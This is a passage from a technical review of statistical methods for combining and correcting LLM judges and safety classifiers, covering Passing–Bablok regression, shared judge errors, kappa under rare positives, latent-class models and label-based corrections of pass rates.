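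Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B, on human ratings, using questions about health. Before training, the judges' scores were about a third as spread out as the human ones, and afterwards they were slightly more spread out. But at most 3.5% of the change in the scores was in the direction of the human ratings, and the average correlation with them rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. In mPBR, the wider spread would appear as a steeper slope, which a team could easily mistake for better agreement with people.

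Other evidence is more mixed. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges rated how comprehensively models reasoned about European human-rights cases. Agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among three human annotators, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Each judge's ratings correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. But the annotators were usually within one point of each other on a five-point scale, so their low coefficient may mean that they gave nearly everything similar marks. If so, no judge could correlate strongly with their consensus.

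On checkable criteria, LLM judges can do as well as people. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had judges and two human reviewers decide whether software specifications met 852 criteria. The reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of them, and a single LLM judgment agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%, but taking the majority of nine LLM judgments raised agreement with each reviewer by only about one percentage point. Judges' errors can be correlated even when answers are checkable. On RewardBench, where one of two responses is known to be better, Kohli's panel was right 92.7% of the time, but the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, higher than on MNLI.

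### Unequal slopes and shared errors

Judges can violate a simple model by responding to quality with different slopes or by sharing errors. These violations look similar in the data, but mPBR allows only different slopes. A panel that Sunkavalli tested appears to have both.

The six judges, each from a different provider, were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, Mixtral 8x7B, Amazon Nova Lite, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 3 70B. They scored answers to 499 school-level mathematics and science questions. Sunkavalli had made some answers correct and others wrong, so the quality of each was known. The judges' loadings on quality ranged from 0.324 to 0.870, so when an answer was correct instead of wrong, the least responsive judge's score rose by 37% as much as the most responsive judge's.

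Sunkavalli's own model is stricter than Dufey's about slopes, but includes a shared error:

judge's score = quality + shared error + own error

If every judge responds equally to quality and equally to the shared error, every pair of judges should have the same covariance. The adequacy test divides the standard deviation of these covariances by their mean. This panel failed the test with a result of 0.175, when chance alone would produce a value above 0.064 only 5% of the time. A panel of three human raters also failed, by a similar factor.

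Neither passing nor failing the test settles whether a panel is suitable for mPBR, as three simplified panels of four judges show. The third column refers to the earlier check that the three products of covariances, such as *s*_AB *s*_CD, are equal.

| Panel | Equal-loading test | Product check | Result of mPBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different slopes, independent errors | Fails | Passes | Correct slopes, if each judge's error is proportional to its slope |
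| Equal slopes, two judges share an error | Fails | Fails | Wrong slopes |
| Equal slopes, all four share an error equally | Passes | Passes | Correct conversion between judges, but the line follows quality plus the shared error |

Because the true quality was known, Sunkavalli could look further into the cause by dividing each judge's scores by its loading, which makes all the judges respond equally to quality. If unequal slopes had been the only problem, this should have made the covariances roughly equal, but the test result rose to 0.343. Sunkavalli's explanation is that the judges also respond unequally to the shared error, and that dividing by small loadings exaggerates those differences. The comparison is rough, because dividing also magnifies the judges' noise and the threshold of 0.064 was set for the original scores. Still, it suggests that a regression that corrects only the slopes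 would not fix the whole problem.

The usual next step is to let the slopes vary in a model that includes shared error. Sunkavalli tried this on the same panel, but the data determined the fit too weakly to recover known values. One panel of 499 items can't show that such models fail in general. However, Sunkavalli warns that if all the judges use the same prompt template, it can create a shared error that no statistic based on their scores can detect, and advises against using the estimator on panels that share a template, even if they pass the test.

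### Can a model separate quality from a shared bias?

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to separate quality from shared confounders such as length. The version for continuous scores works in four steps:

1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. Its entries show which judges remain linked once the scores of all the others are fixed.
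2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a part with a few underlying directions, for hidden factors that influence many judges.
3. Take the strongest of these directions as quality and treat the others as confounders.
4. Combine the judges' scores with weights based on the chosen direction.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs to a panel of ten LLM judges and two people. One program's scores depended on length and the other's on certain words. As intended, CARE put these programs mainly on a second direction, with loadings of 0.74 and 0.29, and gave them loadings of at most 0.10 on the direction it identified as quality. But the two people loaded on the quality direction at only 0.34, compared with 0.80 for Mistral 7B. The people's scores may have been noisier, or the direction may have been closer to the models'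 common view than to the people's.

mPBR's median axis is also a direction that the graders share, but mPBR has only one. The median axis resists a few wild scores, whereas CARE's covariances are sensitive to them. CARE has the advantage when a bias affects only some of the judges, since it can assign the bias to a separate direction.

If a shared bias affects each judge in proportion to that judge's response to quality, neither method corrects any of it, even though mPBR is resistant to outliers.

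They can also go wrong when a bias affects the judges unequally but varies more than quality does. Suppose six judges all respond to quality with a slope of 1, and four of them also respond to length with a slope of 2. Quality and length are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.5. The table shows how strongly each combined score responds to length, relative to its response to quality.

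| Combined score | Response to length relative to quality |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.33 |
| CARE's strongest direction | 1.80 |
| mPBR's panel mean, for normal data | 0.89 |

CARE's default choice produces more bias than plain averaging. mPBR's panel mean is less affected because mPBR gives the two judges that ignore length a slope of 0.40 relative to the others and scales up their scores to compensate. A team that read the slopes would wrongly conclude that these two unbiased judges were compressing the scale.

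Choosing CARE's other direction would not fully solve this, because it also mixes quality and length. Zhao and colleagues prove that CARE can recover the directions when the judges' responses to quality and to the confounder are orthogonal, or nearly so. If every judge rewards quality, this condition requires some judges to reward length and others to penalise it. In their simulation with a dominant confounder, the accuracy of the version of CARE described above fell towards chance. A second version, which uses the scores of three groups of judges at a time, remained accurate, but they had given it the correct groups and a small labelled sample.

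### Do CARE's gains contradict Kohli's limit?

Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduces error by up to 26.8%, while Kohli found that established ways of combining votes close at most 11% of the accuracy gap between a real panel and an independent one. The two percentages measure different things. For example, on AlphaNLI, the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. That gain closes 10.5% of the gap to the 96.3% predicted for independent judges, and it cuts the error rate by 7%.

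CARE's best result is still larger on a common scale. If it reduced the error rate on MNLI by 26.8%, accuracy would rise by 7.5 points, closing about a third of Kohli's 22-point gap. There are good reasons to doubt an improvement that large. The 26.8% comes from UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, and is measured against majority voting; the reduction against plain averaging was 9%. CARE reduced error by 3% to 25% against the best simpler method on each of the six scoring benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also used labels for 15% of the data to choose CARE's settings.

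The panels also differed. CARE's judges were open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Mistral, and they varied greatly in quality. In the test with the two programs, a one-billion-parameter Llama had a loading of about zero on the quality direction, so any method that ignored that judge would gain something. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, which leaves less to gain from reweighting them.

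So the results conflict much less than the headline figures suggest. Kohli does argue that CARE would face the same limit, because judges from the same family are only slightly more alike than others. That argument is weak because CARE looks for factors that any judges share, including those from different families. Kohli didn't run CARE, but AlphaNLI has only two possible answers, so one could try CARE's version for yes-or-no judgments on the same votes.

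## Safety classifiers and other yes-or-no graders

A safety classifier's label has only two values, as does an LLM judge's verdict on whether an answer is acceptable. If the team codes "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, the software for multi-method Passing–Bablok regression (mPBR) will return a line, but the line provides almost no information about the classifiers.

### Slopes between labels

Suppose classifiers X and Y label the same 1,000 items.

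| | Y: unsafe | Y: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: unsafe | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| X: safe | 20 | 800 | 820 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

With two graders, the fitted slope is the median absolute slope between pairs of items. A grader's yes-or-no labels for two items can differ only by 0 or 1, so very few slopes are possible.

| Between the two items of a pair | Absolute slope of Y against X | Number of pairs |
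|---|---|---|
| Only X's label changes | 0 | 66,000 |
| Both labels change | 1 | 81,600 |
| Only Y's label changes | Infinite | 24,000 |
| Neither label changes | None | 327,900 |

The median of the 171,600 usable slopes is 1, and the median intercept is 0. A laboratory would read this as perfect agreement. Yet X flags 180 items and Y flags 120, and they disagree about 100. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, shows the problem. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, X and Y would still agree on 0.18 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.88, or 74.3%, of the items. They actually agree on 90%, so

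kappa = (0.900 − 0.743) / (1 − 0.743) = 0.61,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

The slope hardly responds to the data. If X alone flagged 139 items instead of 80, with the extra items coming from those that neither flags, the slope would still be 1, but at 141 it would drop to 0. The slope would also be 1 if X and Y each flagged 50 of the 1,000 items with no overlap, even though kappa would be slightly below 0.

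Adding classifiers doesn't fix this. When all the classifiers' labels change together between two items, that pair lies exactly on mPBR's diagonal, where every slope is 1, and enough such pairs will keep the fit there. Reduced major axis regression has a different problem, because its slope is the ratio of the two classifiers' standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label depends only on the share of items flagged, and a classifier that flags 10% of items has the same standard deviation as one that flags 90%, so the slope between them is 1.

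The more serious problem is that in the model Dufey uses, a grader's error can go either way on any item, whereas a yes-or-no label can err only upwards on a safe item and only downwards on an unsafe one.

### Do probabilities rescue the method?

Many classifiers also give a continuous probability of "unsafe", but in practice these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed prompts to classifiers a tenth at a time. The probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 as soon as one suspicious fragment appeared.

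Piled-up scores distort the regression because every pair of items counts equally. Of the 499,500 pairs in the example, 319,600, or 64%, consist of two items that neither classifier flags. These pairs had no slope and dropped out when the scores were yes-or-no labels, but they are included when the scores are probabilities. The fitted line then depends mostly on whether one classifier's 0.002 and 0.004 correspond to the other's 0.001 and 0.003. Converting the probabilities to log-odds stretches these tiny differences but doesn't change the number of pairs. If the log-odds of X and Y lie on one straight line from the most harmless text to the most dangerous, the slope is right across the whole range. A team can check this by fitting the borderline items separately, if it has enough of them.

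Classifiers also differ in calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. Lek and colleagues calculated it on seven benchmarks for 13 classifiers, including their own LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average error. The results for five of the 13 show the range.

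| Classifier | Average error | Lowest on any benchmark | Highest on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

Calibration depends more on the benchmark than on the classifier here. Llama Guard 3 is much worse calibrated than WildGuard on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, but much better calibrated on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. If we fit a conversion between the two classifiers on one benchmark, it may well fail on the other.

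mPBR can't detect poor calibration from the scores. Suppose the fitted line gives Y's log-odds a slope of 2 against X's, with the items scattered around it. Y may be overconfident, or X may be underconfident. It is also possible that both are well calibrated on average and Y simply has more information. If 10% of items are unsafe, a classifier that knows nothing else about them is perfectly calibrated when it gives every item 10%, while a better-informed one is calibrated with scores near 0 and 1. Only labels can separate these cases.

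### Agreement when positives are rare

Teams that compare safety classifiers usually report either kappa or the percentage of matching labels, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* compared WildGuard with Llama Guard 3 on a sample in which about a third of the responses complied with the request. In *MUSE*, a platform for safety testing, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared WildGuard with a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using direct harmful requests that the tested models nearly always refused. The counts in the last column are calculated from their published percentages.

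| | WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard and the GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 58 | 19 |
| Only WildGuard flags | 7 | 2 |
| Only the other flags | 7 | 18 |
| Neither flags | 128 | 1,136 |
| Agreement | 93.0% | 98.3% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The pair with more matching labels has the lower kappa. In the last column, the labels match on 98.3% of the responses, but two unrelated sets of labels with the same flag rates would match on 95%. Of the 39 responses that at least one of the two flagged, both flagged only 19.

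But kappa for the same two classifiers also varies with the share of unsafe items. Suppose each classifier flags 90% of unsafe items and passes 95% of safe ones, with independent errors. Only the share of unsafe items changes in this table.

| Share of items that are unsafe | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 |

The classifiers are the same across the rows. When unsafe items are rare, most flags are false alarms, and independent false alarms seldom coincide. So the 0.84 and the 0.65 don't show which pair of graders is more alike. A team should publish the four counts along with either statistic.

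Agreement between WildGuard and the judge was lower on longer conversations than on direct requests, at 62% of 290 responses, with a kappa of 0.28. Much of the disagreement concerned partial compliance, where a response gives some usable help without fully carrying out the request. The judge has a separate category for this, and when Wang and colleagues counted it as unsafe, agreement rose to 78% and kappa to 0.53. WildGuard flagged 59% of the responses, while the judge flagged 35% when only full compliance counted as unsafe and 69% when partial compliance did too. The disputed responses were mostly partial help inside fiction or role-play. Counting partial compliance as unsafe slightly lowered agreement on the direct requests, so it doesn't explain the 20 mismatches there. Two human annotators also had trouble agreeing on whether a response fully complied, with a kappa of 0.56 on the 50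 responses they both labelled.

### Different policies

Where to draw that line is a policy choice, and it differs between classifiers. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis-Guard comes in a "Defensive" and a "Permissive" variant, both fine-tuned from Llama Guard on the same data set. If the two variants disagree about an item, neither is necessarily wrong. Qwen3Guard has a "strict" mode, which Lek and colleagues used because it performed best.

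Some of the disagreement between X and Y could come from a difference in threshold. If they ranked the items identically and differed only in threshold, X would flag all 120 items that Y flags and 60 more, and kappa would be 0.77. The actual kappa is 0.61, which means that they also rank the items differently.

A classifier can rank responses well and still score badly at a poorly chosen threshold. On SafeRLHF, a set of paired safe and unsafe responses, Google's small ShieldGemma 2B classifier scored 91 out of 100 on a measure of ranking that averages over all thresholds, not far below Llama Guard 3's 97. But at the standard threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe items caught, was 26, compared with 89 for Llama Guard 3.

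Policies also differ in what they cover, and adjusting thresholds cannot fix this. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard to label the same responses to harmful questions. The three classifiers flagged similar shares of responses overall, but not in the same categories.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
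| All responses | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Terrorism | 14.2% | 29.2% | 18.5% |

ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but not fraud, so its 0.2% probably reflects a gap in coverage rather than poor detection. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and just under 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the others.

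Indira Saravanan and Fraser call a response unsafe if at least two of the three classifiers flag it. For fraud, this rule in effect adopts the policy that Llama Guard and WildGuard share. If two of the three classifiers had been built like ShieldGemma, the same rule would have found almost no unsafe fraud responses. mPBR requires all the graders to measure the same latent quality, but these classifiers measure different things under the same name. A team should choose a policy and compare classifiers category by category before it treats any disagreement as error.

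### Latent-class models

Latent-class models handle labels directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) sets out the standard version for LLM judges. A share π of the items is truly unsafe. Each classifier has a sensitivity, the share of unsafe items it flags, and a specificity, the share of safe items it passes. Given an item's true state, the classifiers' errors are unrelated, which is the assumption of conditional independence. The chance that classifiers A, B and C all flag an item is then

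π × *s*_A *s*_B *s*_C + (1 − π) × *f*_A *f*_B *f*_C,

where *s* is a classifier's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, or 1 minus its specificity. The other patterns of labels have similar formulas.

Three labels can form eight patterns. Their frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and π. The equations have two mirror-image solutions, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout changes nothing observable. The analyst keeps the solution in which the classifiers do better than chance, so that sensitivity plus specificity exceeds 1.

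This is close to the covariance method for three continuous graders. A classifier's average label is higher for unsafe items than for safe ones by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so that sum is the classifier's slope, and ratios of covariances again give the ratio of two slopes. The three flag rates and three covariances account for six of the seven numbers. The seventh, how often all three classifiers flag the same item, determines π.

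Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known fitting procedure in 1979. It starts by guessing each item's label, for example by majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate each classifier's error rates. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

Two classifiers are too few because they supply only three numbers for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless applied Dawid–Skene to two LLM classifiers of code comments. It started the procedure from 400 human labels and added prior assumptions that favoured accurate classifiers. This is reasonable, but the results then depend on the labels and priors for information that the unlabelled comments can't provide.

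Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found another solution in 1980 for two imperfect medical tests, using two populations with different shares of sick people. Each population supplies three numbers, so there are six in total, as many as there are unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares of sick people). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts the idea to AI by using groups of items with different classifier scores as the populations.

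The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful for safety classifiers. A team might use responses to ordinary prompts as one population and responses to harmful prompts as the other, but the prompt can change how a classifier judges the same response. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked classifiers to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It didn't rise for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses.

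### What dependence does to the count

The seven unknowns match the seven equations only if we assume conditional independence. Without that assumption, each pattern of labels needs one probability among unsafe items and another among safe ones.

| Classifiers | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns with independent errors | Unknowns with any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
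| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 63 |

With four or more classifiers, a team can use the spare numbers to detect some violations of independence but, as with continuous scores, not an error that all the classifiers share. Suppose 15% of prompts look dangerous, and each classifier independently flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. A latent-class model fits these labels perfectly and estimates that 15% of prompts are unsafe and that 89% of each classifier's flags are correct. Those estimates are right if the prompts that look dangerous are exactly the unsafe ones. But if a third of them are harmless questions, such as how to kill a mosquito, and every unsafe prompt looks dangerous, then 10% of prompts are unsafe and only 59% of the flags are correct. The model gives the same estimates in both cases, however many classifiers the team adds, because the labels are identical and the class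 it identifies is the prompts that look dangerous.

On PHTest, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B 20%, WildGuard 23% and Granite Guardian 2B 72%.

Classifiers' errors can also be dependent because harm varies by degree, and classifiers tend to miss the same mild cases, just as judges err together on hard items. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining LLM judges, shows that when the underlying quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene converges on the class model closest to the data. Adding items brings its estimates closer to that model rather than to the truth.

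### Judges that accept nearly everything

An LLM judge's two error rates can be very unequal. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students, then had the same 14 validate the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most validators accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

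Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A validator that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepts everything. Two such validators with independent errors would agree on 90% of the items, but their kappa would be only 0.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Its accuracy would be about 82%, so a team choosing by accuracy would not choose it.

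Voting doesn't remove a bias that most of the voters share. A majority vote of the 14 validators rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four validators object. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, but they needed human labels to choose that threshold.

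These figures also cast doubt on conditional independence. If each validator independently rejected a quarter of the invalid feedback, the majority rule would reject about 4% of it, rather than the observed 19.2%. If each independently rejected 4% of the valid feedback, four or more would reject the same valid item about 0.2% of the time, rather than the observed 4.5%. These predictions are rough because the validators' actual rates vary, but they are far from the observed figures. Some invalid feedback was evidently bad enough that many validators rejected it, and several validators also rejected some of the same valid feedback.

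Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge doesn't help either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that a small model accepted 78.6% of wrong answers and, based on the published totals, about 88% of right ones. A majority vote over many runs would accept nearly all answers, right or wrong. A latent-class model can still use the difference between 79% and 88%, because it requires only that the judge accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

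### Alarms that need no independence

Disagreement between graders can prove that at least one is not accurate enough, without any assumption about how their errors are related. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a test. The team using the graders sets a minimum accuracy for each true label, and a program searches for an answer key under which every grader would meet those minimums. If no such key exists, at least one grader falls short.

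Suppose the team requires classifiers X and Y each to be right on at least 95% of the unsafe items and 95% of the safe ones. Y flags 120 items, so it catches at most 120 unsafe ones and can miss at most 6 without falling below 95%. At least 74 of the 80 items that only X flags must therefore be safe. X passes 820 items, and at most 820 of them are safe, so it can wrongly flag at most 43 safe items. Since 74 is more than 43, X and Y can't both meet the standard. They could both meet a 90% standard. For example, if the unsafe items are exactly the 100 that both flag, X is right on 91% of the safe items and Y on 98%, and neither misses an unsafe one.

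Corrada-Emmanuel's example contains a mistake. Two graders, GPT-4 and the MT-Bench authors, labelled 25 comparisons as A better, B better or a tie. The paper states that no answer key would put both graders above 50% on all three labels, but the MT-Bench authors' answers would. With those answers as the key, the authors would be right on every item, and GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 items labelled A, 10 of the 18 labelled B and all 3 ties. With these data, the alarm should sound only if the team requires more than two thirds correct on each label.

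A correctly built alarm never goes off falsely, but it can easily miss errors. It doesn't identify which grader is at fault, and it never goes off when all the graders make the same mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that the answer key may be the problem, for instance because the question has no right answer. This is a realistic possibility when safety classifiers follow different policies.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without independence, the labels are consistent with any share of unsafe items from 0% to 100%, because the flags might have nothing to do with harm. Repeating the prompt, adding models, or assuming that unsafe items get at least as many flags as safe ones doesn't change this.

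Outside limits on a classifier's accuracy do narrow the range. If a classifier flags a share *w* of the items, catches at least a share *a* of the unsafe ones and passes at least a share *b* of the safe ones, then

(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ share of unsafe items ≤ *w* / *a*.

Suppose a team knows that classifiers X and Y each catch at least 80% of unsafe items and pass at least 90% of safe ones. X flags 18% of items, so the share of unsafe items is between 8.9% and 22.5%. Y flags 12%, which gives a range of 2.2% to 15%. Since both ranges must hold, the share is between 8.9% and 15%. The team should record which classifiers flagged each item, not just how many did. In an application to toxic comments with three LLMs, recording which model gave each vote roughly halved the width of the range. The team still needs items with known true labels to establish the 80% and 90% figures.

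## What labels, reference sets and interventions add

The accuracy limits in that last example have to come from items whose true labels the team knows. The team can also use those labels to see how each judge errs.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share of answers that a judge passes, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *q*₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge then passes a share

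*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

of all answers, and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If *q*₁ is 0.9, *q*₀ is 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of the answers, θ is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The same judge passes 84% of the answers from a system that is right 90% of the time, so the true gap of 40 points between the two systems shrinks to 24 in its pass rates.

The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is the judge's slope, as it was for safety classifiers. Like a Passing–Bablok line, the formula converts one scale into another, but it converts to the labels' scale instead of another judge's. It can therefore remove leniency that a whole panel shares, which no label-free regression can do. It also works for a single judge and doesn't require independent errors. However, it corrects only the average and doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong.

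The team needs a labelled sample to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, and dividing by *J* magnifies any error in those estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference. Suppose people pass 52% of 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge passes 62% of the same answers and 60% of the full set. The judge is 10 points too generous on the labelled answers, so the prediction-powered estimate is 60 − 10, or 50%. This equals 52 + (60 − 62), the human pass rate plus the difference between the judge's two pass rates. A tuned version multiplies that difference by a factor that reflects how well the judge tracks the labels. The factor is about 0.63 for the judge in this example. For a useless judge it is 0, so the estimate is just the human pass rate.

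The published variance formulas give the precision of each estimate with 200 random labels, a very large unlabelled set and a true share of 50%.

| Estimate | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.14 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.18 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.12 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.11 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone. For a judge with equal *q*₀ and *q*₁, it can be more precise only if both exceed about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. The tuned estimate is as precise as an estimate from 320 labels without the judge.

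A weak judge adds much less. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges on newer Chatbot Arena votes, with about 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 for the tuned estimates and 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. But the usual formula would give a width of 0.23 to 0.26 from that many labels alone, so the judges apparently added nothing.

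Prediction-powered estimates also require the labelled items to be a random sample of the items under evaluation. Suppose half the labelled answers are correct, but the system being evaluated is right 80% of the time and the judge passes 78% of its answers. The prediction-powered estimate subtracts the 10-point bias measured on the labelled items and gives 68%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 80%, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

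For ratings, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each mark to items with each true mark. With six marks, the table has 30 separate numbers to estimate. In a simulation with 200 labels, the correction removed most of the judge's bias towards the middle marks, but its standard errors were two to five times those of the uncorrected counts.

### Checking the slopes grader by grader

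A labelled subset can also test the slopes from mPBR. The labels take the place of grader C, the neutral third party in the covariance ratio:

slope of B against A = covariance of B with the labels / covariance of A with the labels.

Random errors in the labels don't bias this ratio, provided that they are unrelated to the graders' errors. An error that graders share with each other but not with the labellers drops out too. The check has four steps:

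1. Fit mPBR to all the items.
2. Draw a random subset, and have at least two people rate each item without seeing the graders' scores.
3. Calculate each grader's covariance with the average human rating, and divide it by the covariance for the grader that mPBR used as its baseline.
4. Resample the items to get an interval for each ratio, and see whether it contains the mPBR slope.

The table applies this to four of the earlier invented panels. The correct slope on quality is 1 in all four. The intervals assume normal data and error-free labels.

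| Grader under test | mPBR slope | 95% interval from 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy grader among precise ones | 1.22 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| An independent grader, when the other two share an error | 0.79 | 0.87 to 1.13 |
| A grader that ignores length, when most of the panel rewards it | 0.40 | 0.69 to 1.31 |
| Any grader, when all reward confident tone equally | 1 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

In the first three rows, the team can use the labels to detect the wrong slope. In the last row the slope is right, but the scores still contain the tone bonus. To detect the bonus, the team needs each grader's correlation with the labels. The formula for independent errors predicted a correlation of 0.95 with quality in this panel, but the correlation with the labels would be 0.67. If the labels are noisy, the team should divide the observed correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability, and estimating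 that reliability requires at least two raters per item.

Two hundred labels are enough to detect large errors but not to confirm a close match. Getting the interval in the first row within 5% of the true slope would take about 1,500 labels.

Averaging the labels at each of a grader's scores can reveal a bend in the line. In the earlier example of a judge with a ceiling, the average quality rises by 1 with each mark up to 9, then by 2.5 between 9 and 10. Chen and colleagues estimate this kind of curve to make their correction more precise, and a team can use the curve to decide whether a straight line is reasonable.

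The check fails if the labellers also reward a confident tone, which is the flaw in reference sets that Sunkavalli's estimator tries to measure.

### Using one correction for several systems

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system the judge grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

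In biology, the judge Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's show how this difference affected the correction.

| Estimate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.048 | – |
| Judge, uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
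| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| Tuned prediction-powered, with separate labels | +0.142 | 0.090 to 0.195 |

The judge got the sign of the difference between the two models wrong, and the shared correction made the error larger. When two models share one set of error rates, the corrected difference is the uncorrected one divided by *J*, so its sign cannot change while *J* is positive. Separate labels for each model doubled the labelling cost. With them, the prediction-powered estimate had the correct sign, but its interval still did not contain the true difference.

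Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. They clearly differed in biology. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the models were practically tied. A team can therefore use this check to reject a shared correction but not to approve one.

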